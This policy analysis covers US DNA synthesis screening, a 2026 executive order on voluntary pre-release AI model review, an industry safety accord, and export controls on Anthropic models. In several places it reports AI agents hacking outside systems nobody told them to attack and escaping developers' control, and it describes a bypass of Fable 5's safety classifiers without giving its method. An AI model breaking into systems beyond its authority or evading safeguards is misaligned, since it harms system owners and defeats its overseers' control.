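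Government and industry mostly behaved as if the old framework still existed. In September 2026, the web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), still described it as a condition of funding but also promised a replacement. Eurofins Genomics, a large supplier, told customers in *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* to expect stricter requirements that October. On October 2, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) warned suppliers that the stricter stage was 11 days away and that the guidance they needed to apply it had not been published.

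The framework seems to have formally survived, because an instruction to revise or replace a document doesn't repeal it. But the executive order it rested on had been revoked, and the officials who inherited the framework had announced that they would change it. In early 2026, a laboratory that bought DNA from a supplier that didn't screen orders probably ran little risk of losing a grant.

During the delay, in June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, wrote to OSTP to ask whether the administration was considering tighter rules and what further authority it needed from Congress (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). In July, the White House issued a separate policy on high-risk research in the life sciences. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health, Jay Bhattacharya, on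 the policy's principles. He put dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or contagious, among the kinds too risky to pursue. The administration was therefore still working on biosecurity during the delay, but its attention was partly on laboratory research rather than on who can buy DNA.

### What the November 2026 policy requires

The revised framework is called the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. The fullest account comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Recipients of federal life-science funding, and anyone they pass the money to, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must:

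- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that NIST has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will write the standards and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. It will also regularly test the software and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. The results of Wittmann and colleagues show the need for this testing. A benchtop machine will have to refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. Outside verification is the largest change from the 2024 framework, which relied on suppliers' declarations.

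A buying institution that violates the policy can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university, so universities have good reason to monitor every laboratory's purchases. Recipients of federal money must follow the policy, but suppliers have to follow it only if they want to sell to those recipients.

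The change of justification therefore did not weaken this measure. The Trump administration dropped the AI order behind the 2024 framework and justified screening on biological safety grounds instead, and the resulting policy covers the same dangers with more enforcement. The main drawback is delay. Officials will phase the policy in over 340 days, to October 2027, so the check on stretches of 50 nucleotides will be fully in force about a year later than Biden's officials had planned.

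*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese-language account, reports that biosecurity experts who spoke to *Science* gave the policy qualified praise. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy but was concerned that someone could still split an order into pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides and buy them from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the benchtop requirement covers only new machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange the many already in use, but they don't have to. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks as well.

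The policy depends heavily on NIST, which also houses the underfunded center that tests AI models. NIST's new duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts that the money will come in time. If NIST doesn't verify any software, no supplier can qualify, and officials would have to postpone the buying rule or leave laboratories without a supplier they can buy from.

Even full compliance would leave gaps that someone could look for. Writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want to keep bad actors from learning which suppliers are lax. That secrecy may be hard to combine with certification, since researchers have to know which suppliers qualify, and anyone who sees the list can tell who is missing.

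### Bills that would bind suppliers directly

Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers in a lasting way. The November policy "encourages" suppliers to screen all orders, but according to NTI it has no mechanism for making them do so, and a later president could withdraw it.

Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act in July 2023. ARI (2026) credits it with first proposing mandatory screening standards. Eshoo had been urging the White House to address biosecurity risks from AI since October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Members of both parties sponsored other bills in those years, including one on screening standards, but Mehta and Hopkins count none of them as a bipartisan requirement for private companies.

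Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026. The bill would have the Secretary of Commerce require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers, regardless of who pays for the order, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NIST would run a sandbox for testing biosecurity tools. The executive branch would also have to review existing biosecurity powers and plan how to fill the gaps.

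The fines would be up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organization, according to clauses quoted in *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, a newsletter article by Fleetwood, who opposes the bill. He objects that the government would gain control over material needed for vaccines as well as for weapons. His concern has some basis, since the Secretary would decide which sequences count as dangerous. But vaccine makers could still order those sequences after a customer check, as they do now from suppliers that screen voluntarily.

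| | Securing Gene Synthesis Act | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | November 2026 policy, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Eshoo and Markey, Democrats | Cotton, Republican, and Klobuchar, Democrat | White House |
| Who has the duty | DNA suppliers | DNA suppliers | Buyers with federal life-science funding |
| Penalty | Not compared here | Fines up to $750,000 | Loss of funding for up to five years |
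| Private buyers | Covered | Covered | Outside |
| Status in early December 2026 | Lapsed in January 2025 | Pending in the Senate | In force in stages until October 2027 |

In his press release, Cotton warns of "bad actors" and promises "American leadership in biosecurity". He frames the issue as one of security, although the threat he describes could as easily be a domestic terrorist as a foreign government.

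Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan have a narrower bill in the House, according to ChinaTalk. NTI wants sponsors to merge the Senate bill with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. It would have Commerce issue binding rules within a year and extend them to resellers and sales abroad. NTI's timetable suggests it has little hope of passage in 2026, and any bill that hasn't passed by the start of January will have to be reintroduced.

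### Where China comes into it

Laws aimed specifically at Chinese biotechnology have moved faster. In December 2025, Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to write a policy that keeps intelligence agencies from contracting with certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers (*50 U.S.C. § 3334e–1*). A broader law, the BIOSECURE Act, restricts procurement, and the White House budget office is due to publish its first list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by December 18, 2026, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). Both measures control whom Americans buy from, so an American supplier that shipped a dangerous sequence to an unknown customer in the United States would break neither.

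Supporters of screening argue that a mandate would help American companies compete. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that a mandate would protect companies that already meet high standards, because lax foreign suppliers would lose access to the world's largest market. Mehta and Hopkins estimate the American share of worldwide purchases at 30% to 40% and add that nearly all the companies selling screening services are American. A US mandate would bring those companies customers. It could also hurt small suppliers, which find compliance harder to afford, so Mehta and Hopkins recommend public standards and a competitive market in screening services.

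The market argument is stronger than most claims that regulation helps the United States compete, because a supplier in any country would have to follow the rule to sell to Americans. The European Union is also considering a mandate, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue, so American suppliers may soon have to screen orders from European customers anyway.

An American screening rule can't stop buyers abroad from ordering DNA in countries that don't require screening. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers and proposes putting screening on the agenda of US–China talks. Two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, already belong to the international consortium. In this field, the China argument can lead to cooperation as well as rivalry. But legislators who vote for screening because they distrust China might resist exchanging the information about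 suspicious customers that would make screening work across borders.

### Security argument or someone else's bill?

The security framing helped screening survive the change of president. Trump's officials discarded Biden's AI order but renewed its DNA provision within four months, under a title about the safety of biological research. The administration then included screening in the Action Plan, and a Republican known for his hard line on national security sponsored the main Senate bill. Mehta and Hopkins say the main sources of the policy's momentum include bipartisan agreement on national security, industry support, and a series of alarming incidents, such as the discovery of an illegal laboratory run by Chinese nationals near Las Vegas.

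However, the security case for screening was made long before it succeeded. Scientists made poliovirus from synthetic genetic material in 2002. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory common standards and tying research funds to the use of compliant suppliers, almost exactly what the Biden administration did 18 years later. In between, according to Epstein and colleagues, officials chose voluntary guidance because it was easy to update and needed no regulator. Fear of bioterrorism alone seems not to have been enough to produce a binding rule, even in the years after the September 11 and anthrax attacks.

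The other explanation is that screening places almost no burden on AI developers. ChinaTalk counts this in its favor, noting that the burden falls "primarily on synthesis providers rather than model developers". *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI all signed the June 2026 letter, which FAI organized with IFP. Yet in 2025 OpenAI and Google had asked the government to shield developers from state AI laws. An AI company may even gain from DNA screening, because a legislator who believes that suppliers will catch orders for dangerous DNA has less reason to demand that models refuse to help design it.

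The letter is some evidence against the importance of the China argument, because preventing biological weapons was enough reason for its signers to support screening. They discuss AI, virology and the tracing of orders but never mention China. They also state that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

DNA suppliers have a commercial reason to want the rule, even though they would pay for it and AI companies would bear little of the cost. Most of their customers have federal money, so a supplier that wants to keep them must screen under the November policy anyway. A law covering everyone would add little to that supplier's costs and would stop competitors from undercutting it. Gammack says that companies that skip screening may win the order. The large suppliers' enthusiasm could therefore reflect public spirit, self-interest, or both.

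A comparison with the government's other measures favors the cost explanation. Officials also gave security reasons for testing AI models and protecting their weights, but they relied on voluntary agreements and guidance for model developers, while imposing a rule with a five-year funding ban on laboratories that buy DNA. The comparison is imperfect because the government already funded most of those laboratories and had decades of experience with screening. It had no such leverage over AI developers. Still, officials could make the security argument in every case, and it led to strong enforcement here, where the companies best placed to lobby against AI rules had nothing to lose.

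## Voluntary review before release and the White House accord of 2026

A government examination of AI models before release could cost developers weeks of sales while rivals launch competing products, whereas DNA screening cost them almost nothing. The Trump administration had spent more than a year removing AI rules, but it took up the idea of pre-release examinations in spring 2026 and made them voluntary in June. In September it asked the largest developers to police themselves.

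### Mythos and the order Trump didn't sign in May

In April 2026 Anthropic briefed federal officials on Claude Mythos and its ability to attack computer systems. A preview of the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected organizations, in a program called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their systems before the technology spread.

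Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst for the administration's change of course. These hacking models probably succeeded where years of warnings about AI had failed because the flaws they found were in software that banks and federal agencies were already running, so officials didn't have to rely on anyone's forecast. The government also wanted early access because officials who see such a model a month early can start patching their systems.

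Officials told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a planned order that spring, and Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. Trump was due to sign a version on May 21 that gave the government up to 90 days with a model, but he called off the signing. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying of the American lead in AI that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". Twelve days later he signed a version that allowed up to 30 days.

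Trump attributed the order's delay to the race argument, and the order that followed had a review period one-third as long. Developers also had commercial reasons to want a shorter review and may have pressed for one. The race argument is a weaker explanation for the loss of the mandatory requirement, because officials may have dropped it before May 21.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump opens the order by crediting the American lead partly to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the review alongside his repeal of Biden's AI policies and his December 2025 order against state AI laws. A reader could easily take the review for another deregulatory measure.

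Section 3 of the order covers the review. It gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified test and a voluntary framework. The text published by the Federal Register makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for the test, which measures how good a model is at cyberattacks. The NSA director then decides what level of ability makes a model "covered", after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The Commerce Department, whose center was already testing models under voluntary agreements, has only an advisory role, through the director of NIST. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement" with testing models before release. That overlooks the center's work, though the security agencies' leading role was new.

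Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it
- work with the government to choose those partners

The order's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, a stage like Project Glasswing in which banks or utilities get the model early to find their own weaknesses. News reports, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, often describe the 30 days as coming before public release. Trump set no minimum for either the government's access or the partners', so a developer could give the government two days and its partners one, then sell the model to everyone, and still have taken part.

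The order also deals with the flaws these models find. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a cybersecurity clearinghouse, later named Gold Eagle, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. If four companies point their models at the same operating system, its maintainers could receive thousands of overlapping reports, some wrong. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which need fixing first and help distribute the patches. The timing of patches matters because attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

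This may be the most useful part of the order, since the flaws need fixing whether or not any developer shares a model. It also fits the security framing well. The order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. CISA's directives are the only binding instruments in the plan, and they apply to civilian federal agencies.

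In section 4, Trump tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The section cites laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. These generally require intent, so they suit cases where a criminal directs an AI agent to attack a bank but fit badly when an agent breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face the following month.

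### What happens if a developer declines

Suppose a company called Northgate Labs finishes a model in October and plans to sell it from November 1. It asks the government whether the model is covered and lets evaluators run the classified tests. The NSA director decides that the model is covered. Officials may share the assessment with Northgate "as appropriate", so the company may learn the result without seeing the test questions.

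Officials then ask for 30 days with the model. Northgate refuses because a competitor is about to launch a similar product. Under the order, the company owes no fine and can sell the model on November 1 as planned. If an official told Northgate to wait for a license, the company could cite section 3(c), which provides that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

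But that clause limits only section 3. Section 5 leaves intact whatever authority other laws give federal agencies. The Commerce Department could put export controls on Northgate's model, as the government did with two Anthropic models in June. Agencies could stop buying from the company. The Defense Department could go further and label Northgate a supply chain risk, which would bar defense contractors from using its technology. The department did this to Anthropic shortly before the Mythos preview, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label.

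Mondaq therefore expects participation to be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that decline risk national-security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. That is plausible for a company with large federal contracts. But such pressure is a poor substitute for a rule, because officials can apply it to a company they dislike and spare one they favor. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar objection to the government's role in choosing trusted partners. He told The Register that it could invite "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

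The design also gives developers a reason not to request a decision. Northgate would have been safer if it had never requested one, since officials now hold a formal finding that its model is dangerous. A cautious lawyer might advise the next company not to ask. A mandatory test would remove that incentive, and OpenAI published a proposal for one on the day Trump signed the order. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI may have had commercial motives as well as sincere ones, because large companies can bear the cost of a compulsory review more easily than small ones.

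### Standards the public can't read

Officials shared draft standards with developers in July and were reportedly close to a final version by the end of the month. But *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) found basic matters still unclear, including how the review would work and whether it was really voluntary. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

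On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups from the left and the right asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy helps the big companies, because they got a preview and open-source developers were largely left out. The complaint is strong, because a company can't sensibly volunteer for terms it hasn't read. Developers of open-weight models also have the most questions, since a published model can't be recalled and may never have a trusted-partner stage.

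The need to protect test questions doesn't justify hiding the length of the review, the rules on trade secrets or the number of companies taking part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and no public version appears to have followed by early December. If so, outsiders still can't tell, six months after the order, whether any developer has given the government a full 30 days.

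The administration has also reportedly considered a regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The model appeals to people who distrust government agencies but accept the need for oversight. But FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. Without a similar law for AI, any developer could leave the new body after being fined.

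### The accord of September 29

Instead of a regulator, the administration got a one-page agreement. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative outlet, quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

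1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also requires companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ...". This is a form of loss of control, a risk that the June order doesn't mention but that was hard to leave out of the accord after the summer's incidents. The companies justify these steps mainly as a way to build trust with customers and the public. The accord covers more risks than the June order, though it relies less on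 the security argument.

| | Review under the June order | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Any developer that opts in | The six signatories |
| Risks | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unintentionally |
| Who examines the model | Federal agencies | The company's staff and an outside auditor it hires |
| When | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | During training and deployment |
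| Standards | Unpublished, with classified tests | For the companies to develop |
| Penalty for not complying | None | None |

Listed companies already check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. But the law requires these checks, auditors apply common standards, and a regulator inspects the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that AI companies have no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, who might hesitate to displease a client worth many millions of dollars.

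The board committee may still matter. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the accord, staff could take such warnings to independent directors, but the directors wouldn't have to tell the government or the public what they heard.

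Trump called the accord "morally binding", implicitly conceding that it isn't legally binding. Existing consumer law might allow a little enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has done so with companies that broke their own privacy promises. It could perhaps bring a similar case against a signatory that publicly and falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor. A promise to have "robust" controls would be much harder to enforce, because no one has defined the word.

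The companies set dates when they met officials on December 3. According to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors would start work up to a month before those standards were due. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since the companies "will aim" to have them meet by the end of January. The deadlines are still an improvement on the September text, and outsiders will at least be able to see which companies miss them.

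Neither Microsoft nor any Chinese developer signed. Meta did, so the accord drew in one major developer that federal testing apparently had not.

### A new name and a task force

Trump's September 29 order making "Super Intelligence" the federal term for AI gave officials until November 28 to propose a definition. The White House argued that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when researchers coined the older term. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, credits Huang, the head of Nvidia, with the push for the new name. Nvidia sells chips to most of the AI industry, so Huang has an obvious interest in making the industry's products sound powerful.

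The renaming complicates safety policy. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything, and some of the gravest warnings are about such systems. In federal usage, the term now also covers a program that sorts mail. A senator who proposed limits on superintelligence would have to explain which meaning they intended, and an opponent could easily claim that the bill would ban ordinary software. Trump has asked Congress to write his terminology into law, which would make the confusion permanent.

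On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and on what responsibility the federal government should have for the technology. Trump promised it would consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and several cabinet secretaries, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of three vice chairs.

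The charter suggests that the Force's report will be modest. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, officials said the Force would leave AI risks mainly for industry to manage. The Force will review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". It therefore has little reason to ask Congress for a new power, such as mandatory testing. Clayton left some room for more when he said he expected "mechanisms developed in dialogue, just like there are in other industries". He chaired the SEC in Trump's first term and knows FINRA well, so he may have had something like it in mind.

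Clayton also made the race argument, telling the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would leave the country better able to deal with AI's dangers. Abiri disputes this premise, but Clayton is right about some threats. A government with the best hacking model can find the flaws in its own power grid before an enemy does. But a developer that works faster has less time to find out why its own agents escaped its control.

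In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. It will pursue foreign governments, international criminal groups and fraudsters who try to compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Both bodies focus mainly on keeping American AI ahead and protecting it from outsiders.

### "Whoever wins AI, wins" and "we can win safely"

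The accord followed two weeks of public argument between Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In mid-September Amodei called for a temporary slowdown, outside audits and international coordination. Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* quotes his argument that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

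Trump dismissed the concerns as a "hoax", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). He said only China was happy about the opposition to AI, wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He also argued that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed, because the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Trump did not deny that the government might need to restrain a developer, but he wanted to choose when, without a statute that would tell him or the company what to expect.

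On September 27 the two men had dinner at the White House. Two days later, after the meeting where he signed the accord, Amodei repeated Trump's slogan with approval. According to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic CEO cites AI benefits and risks after White House meeting*, he told reporters that everyone needed to work together so that "we can win, and we can win safely if we do this right".

This phrase sums up the security framing because Amodei accepts the president's goal and asks for safety as part of it. The phrase can mean that safety limits how fast the country may go, or only that safety and full speed are compatible. Amodei's proposal needed the first meaning, since he had asked the industry to give up time, but Trump could agree to the second without changing anything. If a dangerous model were ready a month before its safeguards, a company couldn't tell from the slogan whether to wait,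 and the accord gives auditors no power to make it wait.

The accord includes a voluntary version of the outside audits Amodei had asked for. His main American competitors have committed to them too, at least in public, so Anthropic is less likely to be alone in paying for them. The accord also concedes that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which supporters of a statute can quote back to the companies that signed. But it doesn't include the slowdown or the international coordination. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start".

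Trump gained more, and sooner. The industry's best-known advocate of slowing down had endorsed winning in front of reporters and signed a document that the president could present as proof of "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more bluntly days later that "the people at the labs" had to accept responsibility, as quoted in The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Senators who wanted to vote against a binding rule could now say that the industry was already dealing with the problem. On the day of the signing, Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate.

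## The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order that set up the voluntary review, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models. The controls forced Anthropic to act within hours, and it shut the models off for every customer in the world. By contrast, a developer can decline the voluntary review, and a company that breaks the September accord faces no penalty.

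### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking.

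Accounts differ on whether the government had agreed to the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials complained to Axios that Anthropic should have waited for the cybersecurity clearinghouse planned in the June order, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. Both accounts could be true if the officials who tested the model weren't the ones who expected Anthropic to wait. Anthropic had no legal duty to wait for the clearinghouse.

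Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Bessent. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models voluntarily. Dario Amodei refused, saying that a "narrow potential jailbreak" didn't justify withdrawing them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, later said that officials had also given Anthropic the option of fixing the flaw.

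At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it disabled both models that night. Its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next Monday, and two more letters followed.

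| | June 12 letter | June 26 letter | June 30 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | License needed for all foreign access | No change | No license needed |
| Mythos 5 | License needed for all foreign access | Exemption for roughly 100 vetted US organizations and their foreign employees | No license needed |
| Anthropic's own foreign employees | License needed | Exempt for Mythos 5 | No license needed |
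| Ground given | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | "Appropriate safeguards" and progress in the talks | Anthropic's commitments |

Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and returned four days earlier, but officials knew who would be using it, since the exempt organizations were companies, federal agencies and national laboratories that the government had vetted. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safety depended on the safeguards that were in dispute. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

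### Why a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to export sensitive civilian goods, software or technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls.

The regulations cover more than shipments because people can leave the country with information they have learned. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, BIS treats the release as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa in Texas opens a controlled design file, her employer has exported the design to India, although the file never left Texas. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count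 as foreign persons.

Lutnick applied the idea of deemed exports to the use of a chatbot. His letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a license for exports and deemed exports of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

A hospital in Ohio might have 200 employees on one Anthropic account. Anthropic can see the account and the requests but not the nationality of the person typing. If one employee is a Canadian on a work visa, any question she asks Fable 5 would be an unlicensed export under the government's theory. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't help, because she is in Ohio. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone.

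The rule also covered Anthropic's staff. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warned that controls on foreign employees could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. He was writing three days after the order, when the government still hadn't said which powers it was using.

### Which powers Lutnick used

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act, which authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

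The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It lets BIS tell a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public comment. The government had often sent these letters to chip companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they usually concerned particular buyers, whereas the one to Anthropic covered all foreigners.

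It is clear which powers Lutnick claimed, but much less clear that they extend this far. Mayer Brown points out that he didn't name any item for which the models were necessary technology. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 had covered model weights, but customers who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive the weights. Rozenshtein suggests the government would do better to argue that some of a model's answers could count as technology if they contain what someone needs to build hacking tools. That would justify controlling those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that the safeguards couldn't block them.

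Remote access is the weakest point in the government's case. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting a customer use software over the internet isn't an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

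The letter's worldwide scope is also hard to reconcile with a regulation about particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence use had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but it found no precedent for using that fear to require a license for users from every country, whatever their purpose.

### How serious was the flaw?

The government gave few details. Lutnick cited the risk of diversion, but Anthropic says his letter contained no specifics about the security concern. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

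Anthropic tried to reproduce the findings in Amazon's report with other models. At least eight, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, reproduced the most serious result. If that is right, the controls could hardly have kept that ability from Chinese military intelligence, which could have used Kimi.

Many outside specialists agreed with Anthropic, which had reason to play down a flaw in its main product. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, and later over 100, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. They wrote that other models could do the same work and that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

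Officials still had a reason for caution. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only safeguards kept the public from using those abilities in Fable 5. If outsiders had already found a small gap in the safeguards, they might soon find a larger one.

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he wouldn't confirm that Jassy had raised the alarm, and said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing center.

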